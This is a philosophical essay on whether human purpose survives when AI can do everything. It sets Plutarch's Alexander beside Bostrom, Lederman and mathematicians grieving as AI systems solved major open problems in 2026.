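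Like Suits, Bostrom offers games to people who want effort and the chance of failure. A golfer could carry the ball to each hole by hand, but the goal is to get it there with a club. Similarly, people in a solved world could set themselves goals that rule out asking a machine for help.

Such goals may still seem fake, because nobody needs the ball to go into the hole, but Bostrom says on Clearer Thinking that other people can give you real ones. If a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. The host, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech, which may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it is. Scott Alexander finds the idea gimmicky in its pure form, where one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, but thinks playing in the World Cup for a community that cares about it would be a natural version.

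Ritual and tradition can also give people reasons to act. A robot can't fast for you on Yom Kippur, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can fulfill that wish. Bostrom compares such reasons to stars, which are there during the day but can't be seen until the sun goes down. He thinks we overlook these reasons now because suffering and injustice are so much more pressing.

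Hammerton points out that one leading theory, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, makes a meaningful life depend on producing something of value. People in a solved world could not do that if their efforts were entirely redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good things around them wouldn't be enough, and builds a theory of meaning on which it can be. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure, which one would need to know to decide whether the solved world is worth having.

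### Sport, religion and honour

Scott Alexander doubts that the later items on this list would survive in a world where everything was known. Weightlifting is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from your genes and your regimen exactly how much you would lift next year, the gold medal would go to whoever missed the fewest sessions. If athletes had robot bodies, it would go to the richest. Religion has a similar problem, because a superintelligence might discover that atheism is true, which would end worship, or that one religion is true, which would make going to church a routine obligation.

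Suits had already answered part of this objection. He held that the outcome of a game must be unknown beforehand, and when critics asked how telepaths could play games of bluff, he said they would agree not to read each other's minds. Weightlifters could likewise agree not to consult the computer. But such an agreement doesn't help with the robot bodies, where it is hard to say what would count as a fair contest. It helps even less with religion, because believers who chose not to look up whether God exists would already have lost some of their faith.

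Scott Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, of zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls really dies. He extends it to a simulation in which you forget your past existence and live for a while as Napoleon, starting with your birth in Corsica in 1769. You would have unmet goals again because you would have forgotten that anyone had met them.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks Bostrom asks the question on behalf of people like himself, academics in rich Western countries. Hanson argues that people from other cultures and earlier civilisations would find much less in the book for them, because it says little about honour, triumph over enemies or having countless descendants. These omissions would have mattered to Alexander. A solved world also could not satisfy ambitions like his, because they are competitive. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom gives the example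 of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy them both, and the same is true of two men who each want to be master of the world. Goals of this kind would not run out in utopia, though that is not a reason to value them.

### More worlds for Alexander

If Yudkowsky is right that new challenges will always outnumber the ones a growing mind has used up, the Alexander of the later version has no reason to weep, but Plutarch's Alexander still does, because he weeps at there being endless worlds. *Complex Novelty* comes close to admitting this. Yudkowsky expects that people who keep getting smarter will have to leave each level before they have explored more than a tiny fraction of it. He calls this "as much tragedy as an improved existence could possibly need" for players like himself, who want to kill every monster and collect every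 point.

Whether endless goals comfort or torment a person depends on what the person wants from them. Someone who enjoys solving problems loses nothing when there are more problems than anyone can solve. But Alexander wants to be lord of the worlds, and each world he hears about is one more he does not have. Yudkowsky's two replies therefore depend on each other, because an endless supply of goals is good news only for people who already value the activity above the result.

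Plutarch's remedy, as with Crates, was to change the person. It most resembles engineered satisfaction among Bostrom's replies, since both change how Alexander feels about the worlds and leave the worlds as they are. But Plutarch relied on reason, so he would have to convince Alexander that ruling everything isn't worth wanting, and Alexander could ask whether that is true. Engineering would work whether or not it was true, and could just as easily make him love something arbitrary, such as table legs.

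That is an advantage of reason, but Plutarch may have had too much faith in it. Mill had been trained to reason from early childhood, and he blamed the habit of analysis for wearing away his feelings. He worked out an explanation of his misery that satisfied him completely, but he remained miserable. When he recovered, the world was no closer to reform, so Plutarch was right that a change of disposition can be enough. But it was reading a French memoir and Wordsworth's poems that changed Mill's disposition, after argument had failed to.

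## When someone else reaches the goal first

Plutarch's *Life of Alexander* describes a different complaint from Alexander's boyhood. When news came that his father, Philip II, had taken an important town or won a great victory, Alexander was not altogether pleased. He told his friends that his father "would anticipate everything" and leave them nothing great to do. He cared more about glory than about pleasure or riches, so he thought that the more he inherited, the less he could achieve himself. He would rather have inherited a kingdom full of troubles and wars than a settled one where he could only enjoy its wealth.

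The young Alexander expects Philip to pre-empt him by reaching the goals worth pursuing first. He would then lose his purpose before he had won anything, whereas the conqueror in the later version runs out of goals but has at least won everything himself.

### Lederman's argument

The philosopher Harvey Lederman worries that AI will leave people like him in the boy's position. His 2025 essay, *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, starts with a belief he grew up with, that making a discovery is one way for a life to go well. But discoveries are scarce, because "a territory, once seen, can't be seen first again". Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911. Robert Falcon Scott arrived a month later, saw Amundsen's flag, and was devastated to have come so far "without the reward of priority".

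If discovery is valuable in its own right and machines make all the remaining discoveries, people lose one kind of good life forever. The argument holds even if discoveries never run out, because the machines only have to be faster than people.

Lederman was drawn to this argument but now rejects it. He thinks that being first doesn't matter in itself, and that a discovery is valuable for what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, understanding, or the solution to a practical problem. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still saved many lives.

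The example works only because the alien never shared the drug. If it had, Fleming's discovery would have saved nobody. An AI company that publishes a cure has shared it, unlike the alien, so a researcher who finds the same cure a year later is not first, helps no patients, and gets only the joy and understanding of the discovery.

Lederman then considers a world where machines meet every important need. He grants that people would lose something good, since helping others makes the helper's life go better, but he denies that the world would be worse overall. He asks what "stranger narcissism" there could be than to regret the end of other people's suffering because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. The young Alexander was guilty of this, since he wanted a kingdom at war to give himself more to do, even though it would have been worse for nearly everyone in it.

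People would also still have projects they choose for themselves. Lederman takes this idea from Suits's account of games, but prefers the term "artificial projects", and he counts the race to the Pole as one. Nobody needed a person to stand at the Pole, and people still fly to Antarctica to ski the last degree of latitude. He also points out that nobody gave up the high jump when aircraft arrived. A commenter, Jason Polak, objected that we watch the high jump to see a human jump, but with intellectual work we want the finished product. Lederman replied that people might come to value such work differently.

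Lederman still expects to grieve. In Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's family lives, the young no longer speak the old dialects, which have words for every stage in preparing a chestnut. The old people mourn this loss, but they don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks his own grief is like theirs. He was trained "to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it", and no argument will undo that training. This seems right. Someone can answer the pessimists and still feel as they do, because grief over losing something they valued doesn't show that the world has become worse.

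### The mathematicians of 2026

Mathematicians faced this loss about a year after Lederman's essay. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Mathematics Just Got Its First Taste of the AI Job-Pocalypse* (Wright, 2026) reports that many mathematicians accused the company of steamrolling Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were about to publish progress on a related problem.

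On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 major open problems the company had given its model, and fully solved 63% of those 372. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Hugo Duminil-Copin won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 2022. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Tuesday night, I cried and it woke up my daughter," and that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field of research. According to 新智元's *菲尔兹奖得主深夜痛哭，吵醒女儿！数学家的体面，被AI一夜撕碎* (2026), a Chinese news report based on an essay of his, the release covered sixteen problems he had raised in talks, courses, papers and grant applications over his whole career.

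Duminil-Copin's reasons go beyond lost priority. When he was young he tried many times to prove a conjecture in percolation theory, which studies how connected paths form in random networks, but he never succeeded. A simplified version led him to Vincent Tassion, who became an important collaborator, and a similar problem led him to work with Michael Aizenman. Ideas from his failed attempts later solved other problems. He compares open problems to lighthouses that people steer towards at night, learning to navigate and meeting others going in the same direction.

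This is a difficulty for Lederman, who looks for the value of a discovery in its effects. Duminil-Copin gained a great deal from pursuing a discovery he did not make, but only while the problem was open. A solution from elsewhere would have ended the search early. A student can still try a solved problem without looking at the answer, as with any artificial project, but it would be harder to find collaborators like Tassion or Aizenman.

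Henry Wilton makes a similar point about the whole profession in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses from mathematicians. He calls open problems a resource that mathematicians have built up over decades or even centuries, and that gives them structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. The word fits Lederman's argument, except that mathematicians can pose new problems, while nobody can make another South Pole. In the same collection, Nicholas Williams points out that working out what the good conjectures should be has always been part of the job, but he is still sad that solving problems no longer sets mathematicians apart.

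Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, also cried in an interview with *Wired*. When Thompson asked him why, he talked about Archimedes, who wrote to Eratosthenes about his own work on curved shapes and predicted that "there will be no lack of discoverers" to add to the theorems he had found. Strogatz reads the line as if Archimedes were addressing him and other later mathematicians, trusting them to build on work he could not finish himself.

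Archimedes was happy to leave theorems for others to find, while the young Alexander resented every town his father took. As an adult, Alexander complained to his old tutor, Aristotle, for publishing teachings that Alexander had wanted to keep to a few. "What is there now that we excel others in?" he asked. Strogatz minds that the proofs were not found by a person, and that a collaboration of more than two thousand years may be ending, but he doesn't seem to mind that someone else found them. Archimedes' prediction that others would discover more theorems has come true in a way, but that is no comfort to someone who wanted to be one of the discoverers.

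Strogatz acknowledges that people deride mathematicians as a guild protecting itself, and he concedes that AI could open the subject to outsiders. AI gave at least one outsider an opportunity to do something great. Thompson gives the example of Shanmu Jin, a Chinese medical resident who used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture after professionals had failed to for decades.

### Buzzard and Thurston

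Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has also lost a race to a machine, and he is delighted. He had £1 million and five years to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it in a language a computer can check line by line. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude formalised a complete proof in eleven days, in 13 million lines of code.

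Buzzard responded on his blog, Xena, in a post called *FLT* (2026). He said he still had work to do, because he had also promised to add basic objects of number theory to a shared library and to write a document to help people explore the modern proof (Claude had formalised an older one). He was excited because machines would soon be able to check new research as it appeared and expose gaps in the existing literature.

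Buzzard's case fits Lederman's theory well. He wanted formalisation for what it would bring about, and Anthropic's success brings that closer. But he lost less than Duminil-Copin. He was already 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, so by his own account mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about it from the formal proof. He had also spent years trying to get computers to do this kind of work. His good cheer shows that pre-emption need not hurt people who mainly want the result, but we can learn little from it about those who love the search.

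In a second post, *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard discusses what mathematics is for. Many of his colleagues cite William Thurston's 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics" for the view that the aim is human understanding, not a tally of theorems. Buzzard reports an example from Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist. It concerns certain equations called elliptic curves, which mathematicians rank by roughly how plentiful their solutions in fractions are. The people who found a curve of rank 29 also gave a geometric explanation. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 were presented only as equations, and Scholze says that "we didn't *learn* anything really".

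Cynics reply that mathematicians gave their biggest prizes for hard theorems until machines began to prove them, and have now moved the goalposts. Buzzard answers that experts always knew a prize-winning theorem came with new understanding. That is true, but nobody had to say which of the two the prize was for while they came together. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, is more willing to accept the charge. He thinks moving the goalposts is part of the job, because theorems matter only as much as people decide they do, and he calls humans "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased". Alexander did think like a runner. When friends asked whether he would race at the Olympics, he said he would if he could race against kings.

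Thurston's view also answers an argument in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). djbinder writes that Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, but that mathematics is cumulative, and "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". This is Lederman's point about territory. It holds for proof but not for understanding, which each person has to acquire for themselves, as people still can with Fermat's Last Theorem after Wiles's proof.

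Borretti (2026), in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, predicts that even this will fail. He expects AI to choose better questions than people do, to teach better, and eventually to push the frontier of mathematics further than anyone could reach in a lifetime of study. He also expects companies that wait for a human to understand a result to lose to those that don't. If he is right, human understanding will stop being useful at the frontier. It could still be good in itself, as Lederman thinks some understanding is, and there would be plenty of older mathematics to understand, but neither would help a person who wanted to contribute something new.

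### Which Alexander the mathematicians resemble

Mathematicians are not in the position of the Alexander who has no worlds left to conquer, although famous problems are being solved very quickly. On 20 November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous, with the help of internal Claude models. According to djbinder, it was one of dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved within a few months.

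Yet new results raise new questions, and the October release left more than 3,600 of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 problems unsolved. Even Xiaolei Wu, who found almost all the major open problems in group theory in its section on the field, noted in Proofs and Prompts that the Whitehead conjecture was still open.

The mathematicians are also unlike the Alexander who weeps because there are infinitely many worlds. Archimedes promised an endless supply of theorems, and Strogatz loves him for it.

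They are closest to the young Alexander, because there is plenty left to do and they fear that someone else will do it first. Alexander wanted glory for himself, while Strogatz wants to belong to something, but both face the same kind of threat.

Philip's victories gave Alexander the army and the control of Greece that he needed to attack Persia, though as a boy he had thought they would only leave him less to achieve. Mathematicians may likewise be able to build on results that others reach first. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that people who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do all sorts of new things.

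But Alexander could build on Philip's conquests only because Philip stopped making them. An assassin killed Philip while he was preparing to invade Asia, and at twenty Alexander took over a kingdom "beset on all sides with great dangers", as he had wished. If Philip had lived another thirty years and kept winning, Alexander's boyhood complaint might have been justified. AI systems are still improving, and mathematicians have no reason to expect that improvement to stop before AI can solve the problems they hope to solve themselves.
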